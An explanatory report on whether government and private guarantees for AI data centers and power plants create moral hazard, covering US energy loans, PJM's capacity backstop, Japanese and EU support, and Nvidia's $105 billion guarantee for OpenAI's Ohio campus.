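# Moral hazard in government backing for AI data centers and power plants

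## Public guarantees, moral hazard and the question about AI

Training and running large AI models takes data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips, and power plants to supply them. The finance economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the construction will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. That averages 3.63 percent of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railroad, highway or telecommunications booms took.

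Governments have begun to carry part of the risk of building AI data centers and power plants. Economists worry that such support creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. For AI, this worry has a financial version and a safety version, which are easy to confuse. The financial worry is that companies may borrow and build too much and leave the public to cover the losses. The safety worry is that AI labs may grow careless about dangerous models because they would lose less if they failed.

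### Moral hazard

Insurers first used the term "moral hazard" for the character of their customers, and economists later applied it to incentives, as Money and Banking's *Moral Hazard* recounts. A shop owner with a generous fire policy has less reason to install sprinklers, since the owner pays for them while the insurer covers most of the fire damage. This can happen even when the owner is honest, because the insurer cannot cheaply monitor the owner or easily tell bad luck from neglect after a fire.

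Bank deposits are the classic financial case. Depositors who could lose their savings have a reason to leave a bank that makes reckless loans, or to demand more interest. Once the government promises to repay them, they can stop checking, and the bank can take more risk without paying more for its funding. The guarantee removes market discipline, the pressure lenders and investors put on a firm by charging more, or refusing money, when its risk rises.

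Adverse selection is a different problem from moral hazard and arises earlier. *Asymmetric Information*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Finkelstein 2025), describes adverse selection as a problem of hidden types and moral hazard as a problem of hidden actions. A public loan program that attracts mainly the projects private lenders turned down suffers from adverse selection, even if every borrower then behaves as it would have with private money. The two problems look alike from outside, so a high default rate proves little about moral hazard.

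An upfront subsidy also differs from a guarantee against losses. A $100 million grant lowers a developer's cost of building, but the developer still bears its own losses. If the government instead promises to cover up to $100 million of losses, the public bears them up to that limit, which makes failure less expensive for the developer.

Many public promises do both, because a guarantee contains a subsidy whenever the government charges less for it than a private insurer would. The size of the subsidy depends on the accounting. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027*, from the budget office of the US Congress, projects $1.9 trillion of new federal loans and guarantees for that year, most of it for mortgages and student loans. Under the standard budget rules, they save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime. At the prices a private investor would charge,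 they cost $51.9 billion. The gap comes from market risk. Borrowers default more often and lenders recover less in a weak economy, and taxpayers take on that risk when the government lends. Neither figure measures whether the support changed any borrower's behavior.

Overoptimism can also lead to overbuilding, since a company that overestimates demand for AI will build too much even with its own money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfidence and the prospect of a bailout as separate reasons why firms take too little care. One way to distinguish them is to ask what would change if the public guarantee disappeared. Overconfident companies expect never to need the guarantee, so their own plans would stay much the same, but their lenders might refuse to fund them. A guarantee can therefore add to a boom without changing what any company wants to build, because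 lenders who would have refused no longer have a reason to.

### How risk moves to the public

With a direct loan, the government supplies the cash. At best it is repaid with interest, and at worst it loses the whole sum. Datta, in *Evaluating a new tool*, calls this "capped upside but complete downside" and adds that governments tend to lend where private lenders will not.

A guarantee is a binding promise to pay a lender or owner if a borrower, tenant or asset falls short. In a loan guarantee, a private bank supplies the cash and the government pays only if the borrower does not. This appeals to governments partly because it costs the budget nothing on the day of signing. But the OECD points out that a lender who will be repaid either way has less reason to watch the borrower. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reported that OpenAI's finance chief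 suggested such support for AI infrastructure in November 2025, calling it a "backstop", and withdrew the idea within days.

With a purchase commitment, the government supports a company's revenue by promising to buy a certain quantity, or to make up the difference if the price falls below a floor. The public takes on the risk that customers don't appear, while the company keeps the risk of building late or over budget. But *The Shareholder State*, a CFR analysis of US government stakes in mining companies, says an unlimited price floor can weaken the incentive to hold down costs. It favors pairing the floor with a ceiling, above which the company shares its extra returns.

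An equity stake makes the government a part owner, so it shares in both losses and gains. When Washington backed loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, it also took warrants, which are options to buy shares later at a fixed price, and made about $300 million on them. Private owners give up some of their gains in such a deal, so public money costs them more than it appears to. Ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because a government that holds shares in a company may regulate it less strictly. The company could then become careless for a reason other than moral hazard.

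The last kind of support is an implicit guarantee, a rescue that investors expect although no law or contract promises it. They usually expect one because a firm has become too big to fail, meaning that its collapse would do so much damage that the state is expected to prevent it. A government may sincerely say that it will let such a firm fail, but investors can work out that it would change its mind when the collapse was imminent. The government collects no fee for this protection and sets no conditions in advance.

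"The public" here includes both taxpayers and ratepayers, the customers of regulated electric utilities. A utility may build a power plant for a data center that then closes early. If regulators let the utility recover the cost, ratepayers cover it through higher bills. This can protect the utility much as a guarantee would, but the transfer does not appear in any government budget.

### Who owns, finances and rents a data center

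Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies that build data centers largely with their own cash flow and bonds. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), counts Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle among them. The categories overlap, since Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, are newer companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. Developers secure the land, permits and grid connection and construct the building. Utilities supply the electricity.

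Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data center. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a campus drawing 200 megawatts, as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes use, costs about $8.2 billion. That includes $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building, and $0.4 billion for the substations and grid connection.

Cloud companies used to own most of their data centers but increasingly rent them. In a common arrangement, a developer or investment fund sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. Private credit funds, insurers and banks often lend the vehicle 70 to 80 percent of the cost of the building and its power supply. A hyperscaler signs a long lease, and its rent repays the loans. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not borrow on this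 scale alone, so they have typically obtained computing power through hyperscalers, relying on the larger companies' credit.

Lake Mariner, a project described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), shows how many parties this can involve. The developer TeraWulf builds and owns the data center through project companies that have borrowed $3.2 billion from investors. Fluidstack leases the finished space for ten years and supplies it to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover missed rent and take over the lease, or to make a payment toward the debt, if Fluidstack stops paying. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

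Every guarantee in that deal is private. Google supports the project because it sells the chips Anthropic uses there, and its own shareholders would bear the loss. The chip maker Broadcom plays a similar role in a separate $34.5 billion deal that finances Anthropic's chips. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the $24 billion of debt that Broadcom supports, but asked for 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion it does not. Lenders without Broadcom's support are also further back in line for repayment, so its promise explains only part of the gap, but the comparison gives some idea of how much a strong guarantor can lower interest rates. Because guarantees like these are private, the word "backstop" in a news story does not necessarily mean that taxpayers are exposed.

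### From a guarantee to a careless lab

For public support to make AI labs careless through moral hazard, four things have to be true in turn:

1. Losses really shift from companies and their lenders to taxpayers or ratepayers.
2. The shift leads companies to take more financial risk than they otherwise would.
3. The effect reaches the people who decide what a lab trains and releases.
4. Those people then take less care over dangerous models.

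Each of the four steps depends on the ones before it. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 24 percent chance. If any step fails, this explanation of careless labs fails too, even if the evidence for the other three is strong.

A public guarantee may shift very little risk to the government. If a developer's shareholders and a private guarantor such as Google must lose billions before the government pays anything, the people running the project still have their own money at stake, much as they would without public backing.

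Government backing can shift losses to taxpayers without changing a company's behavior. If a utility would have built the same plant with private loans, a public loan has not led it to take extra risk. Taxpayers lose money if the plant fails, but not because of moral hazard. In theory, a guarantee can either encourage or discourage risk-taking, as a column about banks on the economics site VoxEU explains. Creditors who expect a bailout stop monitoring the firm, which encourages risk. But cheaper funding also raises the firm's franchise value, the future profits it would lose by failing, which gives its owners a reason to be careful. For an AI company, taking more financial risk would mean borrowing more against each dollar of the owners' money, building before customers have signed, or choosing projects with larger possible gains and losses.

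The third step is easy to overlook because the company that receives the support is often not the lab. A federal energy loan to a utility may lower a lab's power bill, but the lab's owners can still lose everything if the lab fails. Cheaper power might lead the lab to train more models. Trout distinguishes how much of an activity someone does from how carefully they do it, like miles driven and caution per mile. More training with the same care per model may well raise the total danger, but cheaper natural gas would have the same effect. Moral hazard affects the lab only if someone there expects to escape a loss. That is more plausible when the lab itself signs the publicly backed lease, or when investors expect the state to rescue the lab.

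Financial risk taking is also different from carelessness about dangerous models. Being careful about models means spending time and money on testing and security, and being willing to delay or cancel training or release because of danger. A lab can borrow recklessly for chips it never uses and still test every model for months, or it can have no debt and release a model it has barely examined. A failed data center hurts shareholders, lenders and perhaps taxpayers, while a dangerous model can hurt people who never dealt with the company. A loan guarantee pays a bank after a default, but it does not compensate the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or protect the lab from their lawsuits.

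A guarantee would weaken caution only if the lab's leaders believed they would lose less in a disaster because the state stands behind the company. Trout calls this "charity hazard". It is possible, but a guarantee could also make a lab more cautious, because a lab that does not fear missing its next debt payment can more easily hold back a product.

Bubbles can form and AI labs can act recklessly without government guarantees. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that rapid, debt-heavy building booms often end in financial stress when demand disappoints or credit tightens. Debt and mistaken forecasts are enough to cause that stress. As for labs, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them. It also notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious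 rival.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this mathematically without any public guarantee. Each lab gains by being first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists, and bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed adds. Three competing labs cover the final stretch in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common speed limit. Gan assumed the 18 months and set the strength of competition to produce it, so the model illustrates a mechanism without measuring its effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioral evidence. Participants who lagged in a simplified race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, though they were playing a game rather than running a company. But if competition alone can produce haste, a rushed release is not evidence about the effect of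 guarantees unless labs with less public support behave differently.

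## What governments have promised to AI power plants and data centers

The largest US federal loans tied to AI's electricity demand go to utilities and power plant owners, and none of those described below goes to an AI lab. The other large American commitment is a plan by the grid operator PJM to guarantee income to new power plants. Electricity customers would pay for the guarantee. Japan is financing a gas plant in Ohio. Europe and China support computing itself, mostly with grants and cheap inputs rather than promises to cover losses.

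### The US Energy Department's loans

The Energy Department lends through a program called Energy Dominance Financing, under Section 1706 of the federal energy loan law. Congress added that section in 2022 to refit or replace old energy infrastructure and reduce pollution. In July 2025 Congress removed the emissions conditions, which opened the program to fossil fuels, and authorized the department to guarantee up to $250 billion of loans through September 30, 2028, according to the Federal Register (2025). Power Magazine's *World's Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear* puts the loan office's total authority at more than $289 billion. That figure may include the office's other programs, since the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOE Issues Updated Guidance for Energy Dominance Financing Program* lists four categories of project that the office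 can support.

A utility first applies for money for a group of projects. If the department likes the application, it can issue a conditional commitment, which releases no money until the borrower meets technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions. The department then guarantees the loan, which by law can cover at most 80 percent of a project's cost. The Treasury supplies the cash through its Federal Financing Bank, which has usually charged the Treasury's own borrowing rate plus three-eighths of a percentage point, with a further charge for riskier borrowers. The National Law Review reported that the department also reduced one of its fees when it revised the program's rules.

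One part of the government makes the loan and another guarantees it, so the guarantee protects no private bank. For taxpayers, the arrangement works like a direct loan, and the utility pays less interest.

In February 2026 the Department of Energy closed its largest loan package, $26.5 billion for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, subsidiaries of Southern Company. The money will help build 5 gigawatts of new gas plants, upgrade or relicense 6 gigawatts of nuclear plants, and pay for batteries and more than 1,300 miles of power lines and other grid improvements. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026), customers will save more than $7 billion, and Southern's interest costs will fall by over $300 million a year once it has received all the money. That reduction in interest costs is about 1.1% of the whole package each year.

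The department's figure excludes the cost to taxpayers of bearing the risk of default, which CBO includes when it values federal loans at market prices. Latitude Media reports that regulators have frozen rates in Alabama through 2027 and in Georgia through 2028. A lower interest bill will not automatically reduce those rates, so customers' share of the saving depends largely on what regulators decide after the freezes end.

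Cheap loans also do little to protect customers if the expected data centers never open. If regulators let Georgia Power recover the cost of an underused plant, its customers would pay for the mistaken forecast long before the federal guarantee cost taxpayers anything.

It is hard to tell whether the loans led Southern to build more. A former Energy Department official told Latitude Media that the company had applied for around $20 billion under the Biden administration, then asked to wait until after the change of president. The final version dropped solar projects and added the gas plants. The official described the loans as a way to reduce interest costs across the company, "so it doesn't really matter what it funds". This suggests much of the money replaced borrowing Southern would have done anyway. But lower interest costs on one project leave more room to borrow for another, and Southern's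 spending plan for 2025 to 2029 rose from $76 billion to $81 billion.

The $1 billion loan for the Crane nuclear plant has a clearer link to AI. It helps the power company Constellation restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Constellation announced the restart in September 2024, after Microsoft agreed to buy the power for 20 years. The federal loan came more than a year later, so the company had committed to the project before then, though it may have hoped for federal help. Microsoft's contract protects Constellation against weak demand, while taxpayers bear the risk that Constellation does not repay. The Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026) describes the plant's power as affordable but gives no estimate of customer savings.

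In July 2026 the department lent up to $3.26 billion to the utility AEP Texas for about 100 transmission projects. The department says more than one million homes and businesses will save a total of about $685 million over 30 years, or an average of at most $23 a year each. The new lines will serve factories and oil and gas producers as well as data centers, so only part of the loan counts as support for AI.

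The same caution applies to the program's totals. By early July the office had lent $30 billion to utilities, including $1.6 billion for the Michigan company DTE Gas to modernize its pipes. It claimed more than $8 billion in customer savings. The office has also offered $17.5 billion for reactor parts, but that commitment is still conditional.

Companies cannot count on a federal loan before it closes, and perhaps not even afterward. Power Magazine reports that the Energy Department's loan office has restructured, revised or eliminated more than $83 billion of Biden-era loans and commitments. The California utility PG&E finalized a $15 billion package on that administration's last day, then warned investors that uncertainty over the deal would raise customers' costs. These reversals give companies some reason not to build just because they hope for federal backing.

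### PJM's promise to new power plants

PJM runs the electricity grid across 13 states, from the mid-Atlantic to parts of the Midwest. It holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to be available when demand is high, and electricity suppliers pay for that capacity. The auction for the year starting in June 2028 secured 6,831 megawatts less than PJM considers necessary for a reliable grid. PJM attributes the gap to rapid growth in demand from very large users, mainly data centers.

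PJM proposed a one-time purchase of new capacity to fill the shortfall. Its *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) set the full shortfall as the initial target, to be reduced if large users or their suppliers arranged enough new capacity themselves. New plants would receive contracts of up to 15 years. PJM is not a government agency, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve its charges, and suppliers can pass those charges on to households.

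The contracts would protect a plant's owner against low capacity prices. Under the July terms in PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), each owner names the price it needs, and customers make up the difference if the regular auction pays less. Contracts of this kind usually also require the owner to return any excess. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt plant has a contract at $500 per megawatt per day, and the auction pays $300. Customers would owe the plant an extra $73 million that year.

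PJM capped the average contract price at $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, contracts for the full 6,831 megawatts would guarantee plant owners about $1.4 billion a year, or nearly $21 billion over 15 years. The extra cost to customers would be smaller, because the regular auction would supply part of that income.

Owners would keep most of the risk of building late. An owner whose plant was delayed would pay 20 percent of the contract price for each missing megawatt, and would lose the contract after three years. Owners would have to post collateral for those charges when they bid, about $110 million for the 1,000-megawatt plant in the example. An owner would not be charged if a late grid connection was the only reason the plant could not start.

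Customers would bear the risk that demand fell short. PJM planned to divide the cost among local areas based on their forecast growth in demand, and to keep those shares fixed for all 15 years. The local distribution company was then supposed to assign the cost to the data centers responsible. If it did not, PJM would charge every customer in the area, including households. PJM acknowledged that where states had no rules for charging data centers, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned." Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM believed the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers.

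Households could also pay after a default. If an electricity supplier failed to pay its share, PJM would divide the shortfall among the other suppliers with obligations under the program. The July plan required suppliers to post $1.5 million of collateral for each megawatt assigned to them, roughly seven years of payments at the $555 price. That is substantial protection, but it could run out before a 15-year contract ends.

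Six state consumer offices had raised this problem in March, when PJM presented an earlier draft. The Joint Consumer Advocates (2026) objected that PJM would use forecasts of data center demand to decide how much capacity to buy. Under PJM's draft, even a supplier that served no data centers could receive a bill for them. The advocates wanted data center companies to make binding bids for the capacity they needed. A company that had to pay for its bid would have little reason to exaggerate, and other customers would not have to pay for "ghost load", or forecast demand that never arrives.

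The advocates also argued that the technology companies had already agreed to pay. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge on March 4, 2026, which commits them to pay the full cost of the new power they need. The pledge protects households only as far as a contract or electricity tariff enforces it. The signatories also differ in their ability to pay. Microsoft had the highest possible credit rating at the time, while OpenAI and xAI had no public rating.

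FERC accepted PJM's plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, the commission ordered further proceedings on how PJM would divide the costs, how much collateral suppliers would post, and what a utility would owe if it left PJM. It also encouraged PJM to file a revised plan. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, reported that FERC's concerns centered on cost allocation. PJM delayed the auction, so it did not produce the results due on December 2, 2026.

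The Department of Energy backed FERC's position in *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), urging PJM to make large users pay for new generation and to let them build, bring or buy their own. On October 9, however, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan for large users, including its rules for those that brought their own capacity. FERC found that either the rejected parts appeared to lie outside its authority or PJM had not shown them to be reasonable and fair.

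PJM (2026) filed its revised plan on October 29. Distribution companies would now have to report firm growth in large-user demand, and PJM would base each area's share of the cost on that growth. A supplier that left PJM would still owe its payments. But the revision lowers the collateral suppliers must post, which makes participation cheaper but protects other customers less if a supplier defaults. If FERC approves, bidding will open on March 1, 2027, and PJM will announce results on May 10.

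By then PJM may need far less capacity. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts after utilities cut their forecasts of large-user demand (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). That would be less than a tenth of the original target. PJM had planned to adjust the target before buying anything, so it might have avoided some of the excess even on the first schedule. But such a large revision within months supports the advocates' argument that forecasts are a poor basis for 15-year contracts.

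### Japan, Europe and China

Japan is financing a much larger power project in the United States. In a September 2025 agreement that accompanied a tariff deal, it promised to invest $550 billion there. The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation supplies loans and equity, and a state insurer, Nippon Export and Investment Insurance, can insure loans from private banks. In February 2026 the two governments named a gas plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, among the first projects. The plant would cost about $33 billion and have a capacity of 9.2 gigawatts, roughly that of nine large nuclear reactors. SB Energy, part of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, is to operate it.

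Under the US-Japan agreement, the US president selects the projects, while Japanese public institutions bear much of the financial risk. Japan can refuse to fund a project, but the United States may then raise tariffs. The two sides share the available cash equally until Japan has recovered an agreed amount, after which 90 percent goes to the American side. The US government therefore has much to gain if a project succeeds and little to lose if it fails, which is a standard condition for moral hazard. This incentive affects a government's choice of projects more than an AI company's behavior. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio data center campus is a separate, private arrangement.

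The European Union mainly offers grants toward computing equipment. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large data centers for training advanced models. Under rules the Commission proposed that July, the EU would pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating countries would pay at least as much. Private investors would supply the rest. The grants would reduce how much of their own money investors put at risk, but governments would not promise to cover their losses if customers did not appear.

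In China, local governments have attracted data centers with cheap land, subsidized electricity and investment from state-owned companies. Many of these data centers had few customers. *MIT Technology Review*, citing two Chinese news outlets, reported in March 2025 that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused. That figure is unofficial and predates much of the recent growth in AI use, so it is better evidence of a glut in early 2025 than of idle data centers now.

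Even an accurate count of idle buildings would not show that public support caused careless investment. The magazine also described inexperienced investors, poor locations and equipment better suited to training models than to running them. Some developers reportedly wanted the subsidized land and electricity more than the computing business. A developer can profit from these subsidies while its data center stands empty, so it has a reason to overbuild even if no one has promised to cover its losses.

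### Support for utilities and support for labs

The federal loans to utilities may make power cheaper for AI labs, but they do not protect a lab's owners if the lab fails. The incentive problem is stronger for data center companies that ask for more power than they will use. If a company can cancel a project without paying for the power plant built to serve it, the utility's other customers bear part of the loss, so the company has less reason to forecast its demand carefully. Binding bids, long contracts and collateral make the company bear more of the loss.

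The Ohio plant is the project most closely tied to an AI lab. In January 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, the company due to operate the plant. OpenAI's stake could gain value if the plant's Japanese public financing makes it more profitable, but the Japanese institutions have not promised to repay OpenAI's lenders or keep OpenAI in business. European grants could also help labs directly by making computing cheaper, but they would not protect labs from failure.

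The table compares these forms of support. The limits are maximums or planned amounts, and the last column shows who would probably bear the losses if a project earned less than expected.

| Support | Who benefits | What it protects against | Limit | Price or conditions | Who could bear losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Company loans | Two utilities and, if savings reach bills, their customers | High borrowing costs | $26.5 billion | Interest close to the Treasury's own rate | Shareholders and ratepayers, then taxpayers |
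| Crane restart loan | Constellation | High borrowing costs | $1 billion | Repayment with interest | Constellation's shareholders, then taxpayers |
| AEP Texas loan | The utility and, if savings reach bills, its customers | High borrowing costs | $3.26 billion | Repayment with interest | Shareholders and ratepayers, then taxpayers |
| PJM procurement (awaiting approval) | Owners of new power plants | Low capacity prices for up to 15 years | 6,831 megawatts at first, possibly 630 now; average price of $555 per megawatt per day | Collateral and charges for delay | Data centers, or other ratepayers if data centers do not pay |
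| Japanese funding of the Ohio plant | The plant's owners and the US government | Lack of private financing | About $33 billion planned | Equal sharing of cash at first, then 90 percent to the American side | Japanese public institutions and other investors |
| EU gigafactory grants | Data center investors and users | High building costs, but not later losses | 17 percent of computing equipment from the EU, at least matched by member countries | Private investors supply the rest | Private investors; the public loses its contribution |
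| Chinese local support | Data center developers | High land, power and financing costs | Varies by place | Varies by place | Developers, state-owned investors and local governments |

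## Who bears the losses in AI data center financing

Governments have not guaranteed most of the debt behind AI data centers. If a project fails, its owners, lenders and private guarantors bear the loss, in an order set by their contracts. The amount of debt still worries financial regulators. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reported in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread. In July, the Bank had already found persistent weaknesses in credit markets, including private credit (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

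The $300 billion leaves out borrowing by special-purpose vehicles and neoclouds, and the rent that labs have promised to pay. Adding all of these together would count some money twice, because a lab's rent may repay a developer's loan and also be the payment that a guarantor has promised to cover.

### Bonds, leases and loans against chips

If a hyperscaler builds a data center with its own cash, only its shareholders bear any losses. When it sells bonds, the whole company owes the debt, so it must repay bondholders even if a particular data center stands empty. Bondholders lose money only if the company cannot pay.

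Lenders to a special-purpose vehicle have less protection, because the vehicle's only income is usually rent. If the tenant wants a short lease, lenders also worry about what the building will be worth when the lease ends. The tenant can reassure them with a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if an asset is later worth less than an agreed amount.

Meta gave such a guarantee for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, a $27 billion project it announced in October 2025 with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. The funds own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns the rest. Meta's initial lease runs for only four years, but if Meta leaves during the first 16 years, it may owe the venture a payment based on the campus's value at that time. Meta's shareholders would bear that loss up to a cap, and the venture's owners and then its lenders would bear the rest.

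Neoclouds often borrow against their chips. Customers' payments repay the loan, and the lender can seize the chips if the payments stop. Chips lose value as newer models arrive, and would probably lose it fastest in a slump, when many lenders were selling at once. If the borrower defaults, a lender owed $700 million on chips that cost $1 billion loses money if they sell for less than 70 percent of their original price.

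Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, reduces the lenders' risk by acting as a customer of last resort. Nvidia (2026) described the arrangement in an August filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A neocloud buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia commits to rent computing power from it. If the neocloud finds a customer who will pay more, Nvidia owes less. These commitments came to $36 billion in July. Nvidia had also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of neoclouds' lease payments. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said of the company's investments in its partners that "our risk is limited".

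Nvidia's commitments have grown since then. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a total that must include more than guarantees, because the ceiling on all of Nvidia's guarantees was $118 billion on October 25. Nvidia had not yet paid anything under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), which is also the source for the ceiling. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports $540 billion for all of Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers. That figure measures what Nvidia may have to spend, much of it on ordinary supplies, and is a poor guide to how much it could lose.

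AI labs mostly take on risk through long leases and promises to buy computing power. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing equipment, which could grow to 16. At that level, Nvidia expects about $600 billion of sales through 2030. Some of these commitments are only planned, so OpenAI may be able to drop part of the total without defaulting.

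OpenAI's owners can lose no more than they have invested. If the company went bankrupt, its landlords, suppliers and lenders would bear the remaining losses. US bankruptcy law also caps a landlord's claim for future rent at three years' worth, however long the lease. A 20-year lease with an AI lab is therefore worth much less to a lender than a 20-year lease with a company almost certain to survive, which is why developers ask for a guarantor.

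Google guarantees the rent at some of the data centers that Anthropic uses, including Lake Mariner. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack might miss its own rent there, and Google would have to honor its guarantee. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it would lose money on its shares too. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, gets most of its revenue from advertising, which could continue through a collapse in demand for AI. Nvidia has no comparable business outside AI.

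### Nvidia's guarantee for PORTS-Pike

The largest known guarantee of this kind supports PORTS-Pike, a data center campus on and around a former uranium enrichment site in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus and rent it to OpenAI, according to an August 17 press release from Nvidia (2026). Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's obligations and agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia had considered a guarantee of about $250 billion before settling on $105 billion.

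Nvidia's SEC filing gives a lease length of 20 years for each of nine construction phases, but Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gives ten years. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for its phase begins. Nvidia expects the phases to open between 2028 and 2030, so the last 20-year lease would end around 2050.

In return for its guarantee, Nvidia becomes the campus's exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment, with limited exceptions. It expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from one generation of its systems there. At the 75 percent gross margin Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in July, its gross profit would be roughly $110 billion to $150 billion, more than the most it could owe under the guarantee. An independent insurer would not have this profit to offset its losses, so Nvidia may accept risks that an insurer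 would refuse.

The guarantee would take effect only if OpenAI became insolvent or left a bill unpaid beyond the time allowed to fix a missed payment. SB Energy would also need to have the right to end the lease and intend to do so. Nvidia could prevent this by paying the overdue bill itself.

If the guarantee were triggered, Nvidia would have a period to check the facts and choose what to do. It could take over the lease or name another company to do so. It could instead require SB Energy to look for a new tenant, put the property up for sale, or let the lease end. It could also postpone the choice for up to a year while still making certain payments.

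Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) quotes an earlier Nvidia filing that summarizes the payment. Nvidia would generally owe the difference between a lease's guaranteed minimum value and the amount recovered through "a replacement lease or sale". SB Energy could therefore either re-lease or sell, and the contract does not require it to try one before the other. If Nvidia took over the lease, it would owe rent instead of the shortfall payment.

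OpenAI's security deposit and a reserve fund would cover unpaid lease and power costs first, until both ran out. SB Energy would also have to pursue OpenAI's parent company, which guarantees the lease, and claim on any relevant insurance. Whatever SB Energy collected would reduce the limit on Nvidia's liability. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia spends, though that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt.

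SB Energy keeps most of the risk of failing to finish the campus, because Nvidia owes no shortfall payment until a data center is ready for use. The contract mentions a separate payment if a lease ends before then, but Nvidia redacted the amount. Nvidia also redacted the shortfall formula, the detailed terms for re-leasing and sale, and the credit rating that would let OpenAI release Nvidia from the guarantee.

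Rooprai and Bautzer reported in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that SB Energy had not yet settled how much of the money would come from owners and how much from lenders. Nobody can therefore say how far the campus's value would have to fall before lenders lost money.

Nvidia's guarantee could protect lenders very well. Based on Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of construction costs for a typical campus, the buildings and grid connections covered by the initial guarantee would cost about $69 billion. The guarantee's $105 billion limit is higher partly because it also covers some power and transmission costs. Nvidia says it is not guaranteeing the full cost of the site, and actual costs may differ from this estimate. But stronger protection gives lenders less reason to examine OpenAI's finances.

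The moral hazard in Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's lease is between private companies. Nvidia has an incentive to limit it because its shareholders lose if OpenAI fails, and Nvidia must also approve changes to the lease. The guarantee gives OpenAI's owners little protection, since they would still lose their investment in a bankruptcy, but it lets OpenAI rent a much larger campus than its own credit would support.

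### An invented default

This example uses invented numbers to show who would pay. Suppose one phase of the campus costs $12 billion, of which SB Energy's owners supply $3 billion and lenders supply $9 billion. OpenAI fails soon after the phase opens, when the lease has a guaranteed minimum value of $10 billion. OpenAI's deposit covers the bills until a new tenant arrives. The new tenant pays less rent, so its lease is worth only $7 billion.

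The project has lost $5 billion of its value. Nvidia pays SB Energy the $3 billion gap between the new lease and the guaranteed minimum. SB Energy now has $10 billion, enough to repay the lenders in full and leave its owners with $1 billion. The owners' $2 billion loss is the first loss, the part of a project's losses that one party absorbs before anyone else pays.

If OpenAI can repay only 20 cents on the dollar of the $3 billion it owes Nvidia, Nvidia recovers $600 million and its shareholders bear the other $2.4 billion. The $600 million would otherwise have gone to OpenAI's other creditors. Taxpayers cover none of the loss directly, although Nvidia and the owners may owe less tax because of it, as companies in any industry would.

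If Nvidia could not pay, SB Energy would have only the $7 billion lease. The owners would lose their $3 billion, and the lenders would lose $2 billion unless they recovered something from OpenAI. In this example, lenders lose money only if both OpenAI and Nvidia fail to pay.

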